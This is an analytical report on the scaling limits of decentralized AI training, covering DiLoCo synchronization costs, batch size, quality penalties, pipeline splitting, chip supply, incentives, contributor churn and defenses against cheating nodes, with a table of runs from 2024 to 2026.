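Overlapping computation with synchronization can, on its own, at most double a run's speed. If computing takes *a* minutes and synchronizing takes *b*, a round lasts *a* + *b* minutes without overlap and at best the longer of the two with it, so the gain is largest when the two are equal. Overlap could have shortened INTELLECT-1's rounds from 45 minutes to 38, a speed-up of 18 percent. Alternatively, the run could have kept its 45-minute rounds and used much slower connections, since the data would have had more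 than five times as long to arrive.

Overlap also means that nodes receive each other's updates late. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off between waiting for every node, which slows the run, and accepting late updates, which can make training less accurate. Citing earlier research, they warn that accuracy in large language models falls quickly once updates are more than a few steps late. Decoupled DiLoCo, the newer version, is designed to keep a run going despite slow or failed nodes. It matched conventional training with eight replicas, which is encouraging, but that experiment does not show how late updates affect a run with thousands of nodes.

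Reinforcement learning tolerates some delay because most of the work is generating attempts at problems, and the machines that do this need only a fairly recent copy of the model. Epoch AI says these machines often run two to five steps behind. In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2, more than 800 nodes generated attempts, using four times as much compute as the nodes that trained on them. Each additional generating node must download the model and return text, but it does not average gradients with the others. A larger share of a run can therefore spread over slow connections, although the training nodes still have to synchronize.

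### How far INTELLECT-1's connections would stretch

These methods give developers some room to grow, and Epoch AI's example of INTELLECT-1 helps show how much. Its nodes computed for about 38 minutes and then synchronized for 7. Lidin and colleagues put the average synchronization at 8.3 minutes, which would leave slightly less room.

Suppose that a developer trains a model n times larger, in the same number of days and over the same connections:

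1. A larger model needs more text. By the usual rule, training text grows in proportion to the model, so training compute grows as n × n = n².
2. To finish in the same time, the network must be n² times as fast.
3. The batch also grows, but only as about n^0.3. One step therefore requires n × n^0.3 = n^1.3 times as much computing.
4. A network n² times as fast finishes that step in n^1.3 / n² = 1 / n^0.7 of the original time.
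5. The update is n times larger, so synchronization takes n times as long.

With 100 steps between synchronizations, computing takes 38 / n^0.7 minutes per round and synchronizing takes 7n. The two are equal when:

n^1.7 = 38 / 7 ≈ 5.4, so n ≈ 2.7

Up to that size, overlap could in theory hide the whole synchronization behind computing. Beyond it, the chips have to wait.

| Model size | Training compute | Computing per round | Synchronizing per round |
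|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 1x | 38 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2.7x | 7x | 19 minutes | 19 minutes |
| 10x | 100x | 7.6 minutes | 70 minutes |
| 32x | 1,000x | 3.4 minutes | 221 minutes |

With a model ten times larger, synchronization takes about nine times as long as computing. Synchronization is easy to ignore or hide in a small run but takes up nearly all the time in a large one, because the ratio of synchronizing time to computing time grows as model size to the power 1.7, or as training compute to the power 0.85. Once synchronization dominates, a network with 20 times as many chips would do only about 1.6 times as much computing per day.

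To prevent this at a growth rate of 20x a year, developers would have to improve the combination of compression, synchronization interval and bandwidth about 13-fold every year. The 11-fold reduction in traffic per step between INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B is slightly less than one year's improvement at that pace. At the frontier's growth rate of 5x a year, developers would only have to improve the combination fourfold every year.

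Epoch AI estimated separately that compressing INTELLECT-1's updates another eightfold would allow 64 times as much compute, and that overlap would allow another fourfold increase. These gains can't simply be multiplied to get 256x, because the eightfold larger model that compression allows would already use most of the computing time available to hide synchronization. Using both improvements in the formula gives n^1.7 = 8 × 5.4, so n is about 9 and training compute can rise about 85-fold. At 20x a year, growth would use up that increase in 18 months.

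Faster chips do not solve the problem, because they shorten the computing time just as extra nodes do. Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, a report from the Supercomputing 2026 conference, notes that AI chips' speed is growing faster than their ability to communicate. Longer runs would help because they would need fewer chips at once, but the practical limit for a run is about nine months.

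### The critical batch size

The calculation depends heavily on the third step. If the batch could grow as fast as the network, each node would keep the same amount of text per step. Computing and synchronization would then both take n times as long, so their ratio would not change. In Epoch AI's calculation, bandwidth gets scarcer because the batch grows more slowly than the network, which leaves each node with less text per step.

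Developers keep the batch small because adding more text to it has diminishing returns. The gradient is an estimate from a sample of text. Averaging over more text makes the estimate more precise, but beyond roughly the critical batch size, the extra precision hardly improves the step.

OpenAI researchers proposed a simple model of this in 2018. Let S be the number of steps needed to reach a certain quality and E the amount of text processed. Each has a minimum, and they are related by:

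(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

In this model, the critical batch size is E_min / S_min, the minimum amount of text divided by the minimum number of steps. A run with that batch size takes twice the minimum of each. At ten times the critical size, it takes 1.1 times the minimum number of steps and 11 times the minimum amount of text. Ten times as many nodes would therefore finish less than twice as fast and use 5.5 times as much compute. For any given model, each further speedup takes more additional compute, until extra nodes are almost useless.

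The critical batch size rises as developers train larger models on more text, and DiLoCo seems to raise it further. Charles and colleagues searched for the batch size that gave the lowest loss in each of their experiments. This is not quite the same as the critical size, but it should show a similar trend. For conventional training, the best batch grew as model size to the power 0.28, close to Epoch AI's assumption. For DiLoCo with M replicas and N parameters, they found:

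B ∝ N^0.47 × M^0.34

Larger batches also hurt conventional training much more than DiLoCo, so Epoch AI's calculation may be too pessimistic for networks that grow by adding nodes. If the number of nodes rises as n², the batch can grow as about n^1.15 under this formula, and computing time per round rises slightly instead of falling. Synchronization would then take as long as computing for a model about 7 times larger than INTELLECT-1, instead of 2.7 times larger. At ten times the size, synchronization would take 70 minutes and computing 54, a ratio of 1.3 instead of nine. The ratio would still rise with scale, but far more slowly. This is a large extrapolation, since the formula comes from experiments with at most eight replicas.

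Each node would also process less text per step as developers add nodes. If compute grows twentyfold through added nodes, the formula gives a batch about 5.6 times larger, so each node's share falls to 28 percent of what it was. In Covenant-72B, each node processed 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or 24 per chip. After two twentyfold increases, each chip would have fewer than two sequences, and after a third it would have about half of one. Chips run inefficiently with so little to process, so developers would have to use a larger batch than is optimal or divide each copy of the model among more machines.

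### The loss of quality from more nodes

Even with unlimited bandwidth, a model trained with DiLoCo on many nodes tends to be slightly worse than one trained conventionally. Epoch AI's power law puts the penalty at 1.5x for 8 nodes and about 6x for 10,000. A penalty of this form lowers the growth rate of effective compute but does not make the rate keep falling.

Charles and colleagues fitted a power law of their own to the loss:

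L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

Training used 20 tokens per parameter throughout, so compute grows as N², and offsetting M replicas takes about M^0.24 times as much compute. For 10,000 nodes, this gives about 9x instead of 6x. Small differences in the exponent compound over four orders of magnitude, but they do not change the conclusion about decay.

Model size makes a larger difference. The next table gives the additional loss that Charles and colleagues measured relative to conventional training. The compute factors are rough conversions based on their power law for conventional training.

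| Parameters | Extra loss, 4 nodes | Compute factor, 4 nodes | Extra loss, 8 nodes | Compute factor, 8 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 2.0% | 1.5x | 3.9% | 2.2x |
| 335 million | 0.9% | 1.2x | 2.0% | 1.5x |
| 1.3 billion | 0.5% | 1.1x | 1.3% | 1.3x |
| 2.4 billion | 0.3% | 1.06x | 1.1% | 1.25x |
| 4 billion | 0.3% | 1.06x | not tested | not tested |
| 10 billion | 0.3% | 1.06x | not tested | not tested |

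Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 for eight nodes fits the 335-million-parameter model but is too high for the larger ones. This suggests that a large decentralized run would lose less than the simple extrapolation implies.

But with four nodes, the penalty stopped shrinking at 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues fitted separate power laws to the smaller models, which imply that four-node DiLoCo should match conventional training at about 4 billion parameters and slightly surpass it at 10 billion. In their tests, it was still 0.3 percent worse at both sizes. They used predicted settings for these two models instead of tuning them, so better tuning might close the gap. Two-node DiLoCo beat conventional training by about 0.2 percent at both sizes.

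The comparison with conventional training also slightly understates the penalty for spreading DiLoCo across nodes. DiLoCo on a single node, which saves no communication, did better than conventional training at every model size, by 0.4 percent at 2.4 billion parameters. The outer process with its momentum seems to improve training even on one node, so a company with one large data center could use it too. Compared with single-node DiLoCo, the eight-node version did about 1.5 percent worse at 2.4 billion parameters, equivalent to a factor of 1.36 in compute. The four-node penalty kept shrinking by this measure, but only from 0.65 percent at 2.4 billion parameters to 0.48 percent at 10 billion.

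The factor is harder to estimate for more than eight nodes. Under the alternative formula with the number of replicas in the exponent, Epoch AI's factor of 1.5 for eight nodes would grow to more than 1,000 for 128. The IsoLoCo experiment with 128 workers suggested a factor of only about seven, still well above the power law's 2.6.

The penalty therefore probably steepens, but far more gently than the alternative formula implies. If it rises from 1.5x at 8 nodes to 7x at 128, effective compute in that range grows only as the number of nodes to the power 0.44. Twenty times as many nodes would produce less than four times as much effective compute, which is less than the frontier grows in a year. This estimate combines two different methods and models of different sizes, so the exact figure is unreliable.

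Covenant-72B, trained on about 20 nodes, provides a partial check. On MMLU, which tests knowledge across many subjects, it scored 67.1 percent, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B and 65.5 percent for K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in a data center. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation of a passage, it scored 80.6 percent, compared with 84.3 percent for Llama 2 70B and 82.9 percent for K2. It used slightly less training compute than K2 and a little over half as much as Llama 2 70B.

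These results rule out a very large loss of quality at that scale, but not a small one. Llama 2 appeared in 2023, and developers have since learned to select much better training text. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that data, training recipes and token budgets differed between the models. When progress stalled late in the run, they had to reduce the outer learning rate from 1 to 0.65. Settings that work for small decentralized runs may need more such corrections in large ones.

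### Splitting the model across nodes

DiLoCo requires every node to hold a complete copy of the model, which restricts who can take part. Training usually needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the parameter, its gradient and the optimizer state. A server with eight B200 GPUs has roughly 1.4 terabytes of GPU memory, enough for about 90 billion parameters. Covenant-72B was already close to this limit, and its nodes freed GPU memory by moving out data they did not immediately need.

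Memory per node has to grow in proportion to the model. If compute rises twentyfold and developers split the increase evenly between parameters and text, each node needs about 4.5 times as much memory. A model with a trillion parameters would need 16 terabytes, or about 11 of these servers for every copy. This growth causes almost no difficulty until the available nodes can no longer hold a copy of the model.

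Pipeline parallelism avoids the problem by giving each node only some of the model's layers. The layers run in order, so the first node can run its layers and send the results, called activations, to the next node. Gradients return through the nodes in the opposite order. While one node works on a piece of text, the others can work on different pieces.

Avraham and colleagues used this method for Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model divided into seven stages. Over 40 days, 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, helped train it on 500 billion tokens. Normally, the activations sent between two stages are hundreds of megabits for each small batch of text, too much for home connections. The developers restricted the activations to a small set of possible directions, which reduced the traffic about a hundredfold. Nodes that held the same stage also occasionally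 averaged a small fraction of their parameters, without waiting for each other.

The run processed 63 percent as many tokens per unit of computing power as a centralized run on H100s. If that share stayed the same in larger runs, it would reduce effective compute but not its growth rate. One run is not enough to establish whether the share would hold, but there is a reason to expect communication between stages to take less time relative to computation as runs grow.

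The reason is what the paper on SWARM, an earlier system for pipeline training over slow connections, calls the square-cube law. A layer's width is how many numbers it passes on for each token. Each of those numbers depends on all the numbers that came in, so the layer's computing grows with the square of its width, while the data it sends grows only in proportion to the width. Doubling the width doubles the traffic and quadruples the computing. Similarly, doubling the edge of a cube increases its volume by a larger factor than its surface area.

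If a model grows tenfold and its width and depth increase in proportion, its width roughly doubles. Communication per unit of computing then falls by more than half, as long as each node holds the same number of layers. This suggests that not every communication problem gets worse with scale, although INTELLECT-1's synchronization does in Epoch AI's calculation.

The benefit has a limit because a layer's memory also grows with the square of its width. A typical layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, which take up 192d² bytes during training. A consumer chip with 24 gigabytes can hold a layer up to about 11,000 wide. A layer of Covenant-72B, with a width of 8,192, would fit, but a layer of the largest Llama 3 model, with a width of 16,384, would not. Developers can divide a layer further, for example by putting the "experts" of a mixture-of-experts model on different nodes. That requires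 other exchanges of data, to which the square-cube law may not apply.

Longer pipelines also need more text in progress at once. In a simple schedule with s stages and m pieces of text per step, each node is idle (s − 1) / (m + s − 1) of the time. With seven stages and 24 pieces, that is 20 percent. With 70 stages, staying at 20 percent takes 276 pieces. The batch therefore has to grow with the length of the pipeline, and eventually it exceeds the critical batch size. Nodes can avoid the idle time by starting on new text before they have all the updates from the old, but they then train with out-of-date parameters.

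Splitting the model into stages reduces the penalty for adding nodes because it leaves fewer copies to synchronize. A network of 1,000 nodes with seven stages has about 143 copies instead of 1,000, which would lower the penalty from about 3.8x to 2.6x under Epoch AI's power law. But if the network grows and the number of stages does not, the number of copies rises in proportion to the number of nodes, and the penalty rises again.

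## Finding, paying for and coordinating the computers

Every additional node is a machine whose owner has to agree to lend it. Running time and utilization also affect a run's compute, but both have firm limits, and the speed of a node rises about as fast as chips improve. Sustained twentyfold growth therefore has to come mainly from more nodes or larger ones.

### How far each factor can rise

Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, but little of the increase came from more nodes. INTELLECT-1 peaked at 14 nodes, while Lidin and colleagues report an average of 16.9 for Covenant-72B, with a cap of 20. Each node had eight chips in both runs. Covenant-72B's newer chips were about 2.5 times as fast, based on the speeds in the forum post *Slowdown After 2028*. The length of Covenant-72B's rounds implies that it ran for at least 80 days, compared with 42 for INTELLECT-1.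 Faster chips and the longer run together account for a nearly fivefold increase, so changes in node count and utilization account for at most a factor of 1.7.

Better utilization can provide only a one-time gain. In Pluralis-8B, Avraham and colleagues found that the two pipeline stages that Pluralis ran entirely on its own machines reached 36 to 39 percent of rated speed, about the same as in INTELLECT-1. The stages that relied on outside contributors reached only about 20 percent. Closing that gap would nearly double the computing power those contributors' machines deliver.

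Nodes get faster as owners replace their chips. At the rate of improvement per dollar that Epoch AI measures, owners with constant budgets would supply about 1.5 times as much computing power each year.

The limit on running time comes from the cost of starting too early. Suppose a developer needs a model by a fixed date. An earlier start gives a longer run, but on older chips and with older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a rate g, a run of length L is worth L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, so:

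L = 1 / ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Uncertainty in the inputs gives a range of 6 to 14 months. If frontier runs keep growing at their present 1.4x a year, they would reach the limit around May 2027.

A decentralized network can partly avoid this trade-off, because owners can bring newer chips while the run continues. During the 40-day Pluralis-8B run, the share of RTX 4090 graphics cards among contributors fell from 32 to 9 percent as newer cards replaced them. If only progress in algorithms mattered, the limit on run length would be 1 / ln 3 years, or about 11 months, which is about four times as long as an 80-day run.

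### The supply of chips

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI chips at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same total computing power. The largest data centers held about 300,000, less than 2 percent of the total. By November 2026 the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, held 1.5 million. If the world's stock kept growing at its earlier rate of 3.3x a year, it is now about 43 million, and Colossus 2 has about 3.5 percent of it.

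Templar, on which Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B, was the largest decentralized network at that time. Epoch AI put its effective throughput at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, compared with 3 × 10²⁰ for a frontier data center.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the training run. In an average round of Covenant-72B, 16.9 nodes processed about 200 million tokens in a little over 21 minutes. At 6 × 72 billion operations per token, that is about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. Epoch AI may have counted the chips' rated speed instead. An average of 24.4 nodes were active, including those whose updates the network did not use. Their chips have a combined rated speed of about 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 8-bit arithmetic. By the lower estimate, the frontier data center was more than 4,000 times as fast as Templar, rather than 300.

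The world has enough chips for a much larger network. One percent of the December 2025 stock, running at 40 percent of its rated speed, would be about 900 times as fast as the Covenant-72B run. But much of the stock belongs to companies that want it for themselves. It includes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, most of which are in those companies' own data centers. Epoch AI expects frontier companies to have little interest in training over the internet, because they can afford more efficient facilities.

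### Why idle chips are not free

Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) argues that a decentralized network has a lasting advantage because it uses devices that people have already paid for. The purchase price is indeed irrelevant once someone owns a chip, but the other things the owner could do with it still matter.

Owners of idle chips can rent them out. BitTorrent (2026), which sells access to a competing network, says the hourly price of an H100 on specialized clouds rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. A run the size of Grok 4's would take about 350 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization, or about $800 million at the March price. Owners who lent their chips for nothing would forgo that income. If nobody wanted to rent the chips, the main cost would be electricity, about $25 million at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

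Inference, which means running finished models, competes with training for computers' spare hours. HotHardware's *Get Paid To Run AI* describes a network that offers to pay owners of gaming computers to run inference, and BitTorrent launched a similar service in June 2026. Inference suits scattered machines better than training does, because one machine can often answer a request alone. If these services succeed, training networks will have to match what they pay.

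Many idle machines are also unsuitable. Pluralis-8B required 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of ordinary memory, a 200-megabit download connection and a network delay of at most 80 milliseconds. Among consumer graphics cards, only expensive ones have 24 gigabytes of memory. The median contributor's machine had 504 gigabytes of ordinary memory, far more than a gaming computer normally has, and 45 percent of the machines used workstation or data-center cards. Many of the machines were probably professional or rented.

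Machines that are free only at night are even less useful. A new machine in Pluralis-8B had to download the current state of its part of the model and then follow the run for 500 steps, or about seven hours at the run's usual pace, before its parameters counted in the averages. A computer available from midnight to eight would spend nearly all of that time catching up.

Registered machines also outnumber active ones. Acurast, which pays for computing on smartphones, said that 335,000 phones had joined its network but only about 40,000 were fully active on an average day (Comben, 2026, *Can decentralized phone networks power the AI revolution?*).

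### Folding@home and the limits of volunteers

Folding@home, which simulates how proteins move for medical research, is the largest volunteer computing project so far. It began in 2000 and had about 30,000 volunteers in February 2020. After it began studying the coronavirus, it passed 400,000 volunteers by mid-March, according to Communications of the ACM. Strait (2020) reported in June that more than 4 million computers were contributing.

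Epoch AI gives the project's peak speed as 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. A training run at that speed would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly as much as GPT-4's training and twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

Folding@home's peak overstates what volunteers could contribute to a training run. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) explains that the project's total included every processor that had returned work in the previous 50 days, so the machines were not all running at once. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) gives a peak of only 1.2 × 10¹⁸ and notes that 1.4 million of the 2 million devices were ordinary processors, not graphics chips. Folding@home also divides its work into independent pieces, so a slow computer delays only its own piece, whereas the nodes in a training run have to combine their results.

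The project shrank after its 2020 peak. In the thread *Over 2 exaflops!* on the project's forum, users discussed a very large contributor, apparently on rented Amazon machines, whose output had dropped sharply. They expected the project's total to fall once that contributor's work was more than 50 days old.

This history gives little support to the idea that growth depends on size, because timing mattered far more. The project had about 30,000 volunteers after twenty years of recruiting, and a global emergency multiplied that number a hundredfold in four months. A training network that relied on volunteers would need a cause with similar appeal and to keep people interested until the run finished.

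### Bitcoin and the price of paid participants

Bitcoin attracts computers by paying their owners. These "miners" compete to find a number that validates the next batch of transactions, and the winner receives new bitcoins. Together they make about 943 × 10¹⁸ guesses, or 943 exahashes, per second. Epoch AI multiplied this speed by one mining company's cost of $30 million per exahash per second and estimated that the miners' equipment is worth about $30 billion. That is enough to build a one-gigawatt AI data center, which Epoch AI calculates could support a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about six times Grok 4's.

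Long, who works at Pluralis and so has a stake in the answer, reaches a more optimistic conclusion by comparing electricity use. He estimates that Bitcoin drew 17 gigawatts in 2022, about 70 times as much as the 350,000 H100s that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 would draw. But money is the better basis for comparison because owners have to buy the machines, and mining machines cost far less per watt than AI chips. The cost figures Epoch AI used imply about $2 of mining equipment and infrastructure per watt, while Comben gives $38 billion for a one-gigawatt AI data center, or $38 per watt.

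Growth in Bitcoin's computing power also slowed. Its public record of mining difficulty implies about 10¹¹ guesses per second in January 2011, 7 × 10¹⁷ in January 2016 and 9 × 10²⁰ in late 2025. The rate grew more than 20x a year for the first five years and about 2x a year for the next ten. Some of the early growth came from switching from ordinary processors to graphics chips and then to specialized mining chips, which miners could do only once. The price of a bitcoin also rose over a thousandfold in those five years, compared with about 200-fold in the following ten. The slowdown fits growth that depends on size, but slower growth in payments to miners could explain part of it.

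Bitcoin miners receive about 164,000 new bitcoins a year, worth roughly $15 billion at late-2025 prices, or half the estimated value of their equipment. These payments led companies to buy specialized machines and build sites for them, and Bitcoin grew mainly this way rather than by using idle computers. A training network could reach frontier scale the same way, but it would need billions of dollars a year from investors, customers or buyers of its cryptocurrency.

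Epoch AI estimates that decentralized networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold, based on the sizes of Folding@home and Bitcoin. Those multiples imply a starting speed of about 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, close to the actual speed of the Covenant-72B run. The same two cases would allow only about 3- to 300-fold growth from the 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second that Epoch AI gives for Templar.

### Lead times at the frontier

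Companies at the frontier face a different obstacle. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, Second and Ho (2025) argue that larger investments take longer to produce results. Investors are reluctant to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once, so they wait to see what one expansion earns before paying for the next.

| Investment in compute | Main constraint | Lead time |
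|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | About zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

The lead time rises by about a year for every tenfold increase in investment. Second and Ho estimate that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2x a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to about 2035.

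The five-year delay looks surprisingly long, since going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is only 1.82 tenfold increases. It makes sense if the extra wait applies to every expansion along the way. Let s be the number of tenfold increases so far, and suppose that each 2.2x expansion takes 1 + s years instead of one. A tenfold increase contains about 2.9 such expansions, so the total time is:

Without longer lead times: 2.9 × 1.82 ≈ 5.3 years

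With longer lead times: 2.9 × (1.82 + 1.82² / 2) ≈ 10.1 years

Counting from September 2025, when the article appeared, these give about early 2031 and late 2035, close to the published dates. Growth has no ceiling here, but its rate falls with scale, from 2.2x a year at $15 billion to 1.5x at $150 billion and 1.3x at $1 trillion.

Second and Ho acknowledge that the delay could be shorter. xAI built the first Colossus data center in 122 days, companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and better tests of AI models might reveal their economic value earlier. They also think it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months to the lead time, which would cut the total delay in the calculation above to about 1.6 years. Their argument applies to a company's total stock of compute, so training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another one or two years if companies gave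 them a larger share of that compute.

The weakest step is the assumption that companies start each expansion only after the last one has proved worthwhile. A company that starts a new site every year still gains a site every year, even if each takes two years to build. Meta's Hyperion site is due to have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and developers have to commit to projects of that size long before they know what today's models will earn. Second and Ho's delay is therefore better read as an upper estimate of the effect of lead times, unless investors become more cautious.

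Networks that borrow existing machines avoid these waits while they are small. Outside contributors filled all 60 places in Pluralis-8B within two days. But decentralized projects have so far operated at a scale where a company renting chips wouldn't have to wait long either. Second and Ho say that rented chips can support runs on the order of 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice the compute used to train Covenant-72B, with almost no lead time.

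A much larger network would depend on chips that other people had ordered, housed and connected to power years earlier. If it paid owners to buy new chips, as Bitcoin did, they would have to wait for delivery, and eventually chip factories would be unable to keep up. But small owners can often fit a few servers into an existing building with spare power, so thousands of them could expand without waiting for a new power plant.

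### Mixed hardware and machines that leave

The number of people who have taken part in a decentralized run is easy to overstate. Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor nodes over the whole Pluralis run, while Fair Observer says that Pluralis trained its model across "thousands" of graphics chips.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Covenant-72B | Pluralis-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes at one time | At most 14 | 16.9 on average | About 61 from contributors and 44 from Pluralis |
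| Participants over the run | 30 providers | At least 70 | 330 contributor nodes |
| Typical node | Server with 8 H100s | Server with 8 B200s | Machine with a consumer or workstation card |
| Admission | By invitation | Open, with scored updates | Open, with entry checks |

Pluralis could have admitted more machines. Clients at 612 internet addresses tried to join, but only 208 got in, mostly because the run was full. Demand was still modest. If every address had supplied one typical machine at the run's usual efficiency, together they would have been about as fast as INTELLECT-1's 112 H100s.

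Pluralis capped participation partly to protect the training. Each new machine forces the network to reorganize the directory that machines use to find one another, so the system admits them gradually. Extra copies of a stage can also diverge. The last pipeline stage limited the speed of the whole run, but the developers chose not to add machines there because they expected slower learning to outweigh the gain in speed.

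Contributors' machines joined the run 669 times and left 607 times, with some joining more than once. The run had about 60 places and was open to the public for five weeks, so the average stay was about three and a half days. At the same turnover rate, a network of 100,000 machines would lose one every three seconds. By comparison, Meta's Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s was interrupted unexpectedly about every three hours.

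Agora, the software behind Pluralis-8B, sends each piece of text through whichever machines are available and gives more work to faster ones. If a machine drops out, the others continue. In tests on models with about a billion parameters, training worked even when some machines were ten times faster than others, and got worse only when fewer than about 85 percent of the machines took part in the averaging.

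Losing many contributors at once is more dangerous than steady turnover. A large group left Pluralis-8B together about two thirds of the way through, which disturbed the training loss for a few thousand steps before it recovered. In a paid network, a fall in the value of the reward could make many owners leave at once. Covenant-72B had too few participants, so the run needed more time to reach its target number of tokens, and its developers had to hold the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps.

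### Dishonest contributors and rewards

Payment also gives participants a reason to cheat, since they could submit random numbers or copy another node's update and still collect the reward. A saboteur could also try to damage the model. Long explains that simply averaging the updates offers no protection, because one large enough false update can overwhelm all the honest ones.

Bitcoin has an easy version of this problem, because anyone can verify a winning guess with a single quick calculation. There is no equally cheap proof that a node trained honestly. Covenant-72B used a system called Gauntlet to look for evidence instead:

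1. A validator assigns each node some of the training text.
2. After a round, it applies a node's update to the model and measures whether predictions improve on a small sample of text.
3. It compares the improvement on the node's assigned text with the improvement on other text. If the other text improves more, the node probably did not train on its own share and gets a negative score.
4. It combines these results with the node's past record and selects the updates to use.

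The validator tests only some of the nodes in each round to limit the work of checking. The system also rescales the updates so that an unusually large one cannot dominate. On average, it used about 17 of 24 submissions per round. The developers kept spare nodes ready to replace any that left, so the unused submissions were not necessarily dishonest.

Agora relies more on controlling who can join. A central service checks that a machine is fast enough and runs unmodified software, then gives it a credential that expires unless the service renews it. Other machines refuse connections from any machine without a credential. This makes it easy to expel a participant but gives the operator considerable power over a supposedly decentralized network.

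Epoch AI recognizes that mixed hardware, unreliable nodes and lack of trust make decentralized training harder, but thinks none of them will ultimately prevent it at scale. The evidence is good for slow or unreliable nodes, since Pluralis-8B kept training through hundreds of departures, but weaker for dishonest ones. SWARM and Tasklets, which Epoch AI cites in support, address mixed and unreliable hardware rather than dishonesty. Long reviews a method that can tolerate just over 9 percent malicious nodes, but says such methods do not extend to models split across machines. No run has yet tested Gauntlet or Agora against thousands of participants with large sums at stake.

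Checking updates need not make a network's growth rate fall. If each update takes a fixed amount of work to inspect, checking takes up the same share of the network's total work as the network grows. But attackers may try harder, because a larger and more valuable run offers more to steal or sabotage.

Funding for decentralized training has been unstable. Participants in Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized pretraining run, earned rewards through Bittensor, which Fortune (2025) describes as an attempt to adapt Bitcoin's payment scheme to AI. Bittensor pays in its own cryptocurrency, TAO, and in December 2025 it halved the rate at which it issues new coins. In April 2026, Covenant AI, the team behind the run, left the network and lost the system that paid its participants. It accused Bittensor's founder of controlling the network despite its promise of decentralization. TAO fell 15 percent,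 according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*.

Long proposes to pay contributors with a share of the model instead. They could use or sell the right to run it, so a more useful model would bring in more machines, which could train a better model. This works only if nobody can copy the complete model and offer it more cheaply. Covenant AI published its model for anyone to download, which helps outside researchers but leaves contributors with nothing exclusive to sell.

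## Whether decentralized training has already slowed, and when it could reach the frontier

The difficulty of connecting, recruiting and paying thousands of owners suggests that the growth of decentralized training will slow at some point. Developers have published enough runs since late 2024 for a rough check of whether it already has.

### The largest runs from 2024 to 2026

The first decentralized training runs were tiny. Lidin and colleagues cite one from 2021 that only approved contributors could join. In July 2024, *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reported a run that spanned three countries on two continents and kept its chips computing 90 to 95 percent of the time. A few months later, INTELLECT-1 trained a model nine times as large.

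| Run | Date | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenDiLoCo | July 2024 | 1.1 billion | – | – | Prime Intellect |
| INTELLECT-1 | October to November 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | Invited providers |
| Pluralis Protocol Model | 2025 | 8 billion | – | 6 × 10²² or more | Pluralis |
| Pluralis volunteer run | 2025 | 7.5 billion | – | – | Volunteers |
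| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | Published March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Anyone with a suitable server |
| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | Anyone who passed the entry checks |

A dash means no reliable figure is available. Most of the compute figures come from the formula 6 × N × D. The figure for the Pluralis Protocol Model is the bottom of Epoch AI's range. The figure for Pluralis-8B was measured by Avraham and colleagues and is slightly above the 2.6 × 10²² that the formula gives.

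The table leaves out INTELLECT-2 because Prime Intellect used reinforcement learning to improve an existing 32-billion-parameter model instead of training one from scratch. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* mentions a 15-billion-parameter test model from 2024, which the table also leaves out because too little is known about its training.

Covenant-72B still seems to be the largest decentralized model by parameter count. Fair Observer described it that way in July 2026, and no larger completed run appears to have followed.

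Pluralis-8B came later but used only a fifteenth as much compute. Its size is poor evidence of a slowdown, because Pluralis kept it small on purpose. The company limited the number of contributors, and it excluded nearly all data-center chips to test its system under the hardest conditions. Avraham and colleagues say nothing in the software prevents larger machines from joining.

### How much of the planned training developers completed

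INTELLECT-1 processed its full trillion tokens. Covenant-72B also reached its target, though more slowly than planned because too few nodes took part.

Consilience stopped far short of the roughly 20 trillion tokens that Nous had reportedly planned to train it on. The version that Lidin and colleagues tested had processed only 1.2 trillion, or 6 percent. They described the run as ongoing in March 2026, but that was probably out of date. The Psyche Foundation, which publishes models from Nous's training network, last updated its 40-billion-parameter models in August 2025, and by that October its newer models had only 4 billion parameters. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* calls Consilience the largest distributed pretraining run ever. It says that Nous, having shown that training over the internet works, will instead train several models in parallel and focus on their quality.

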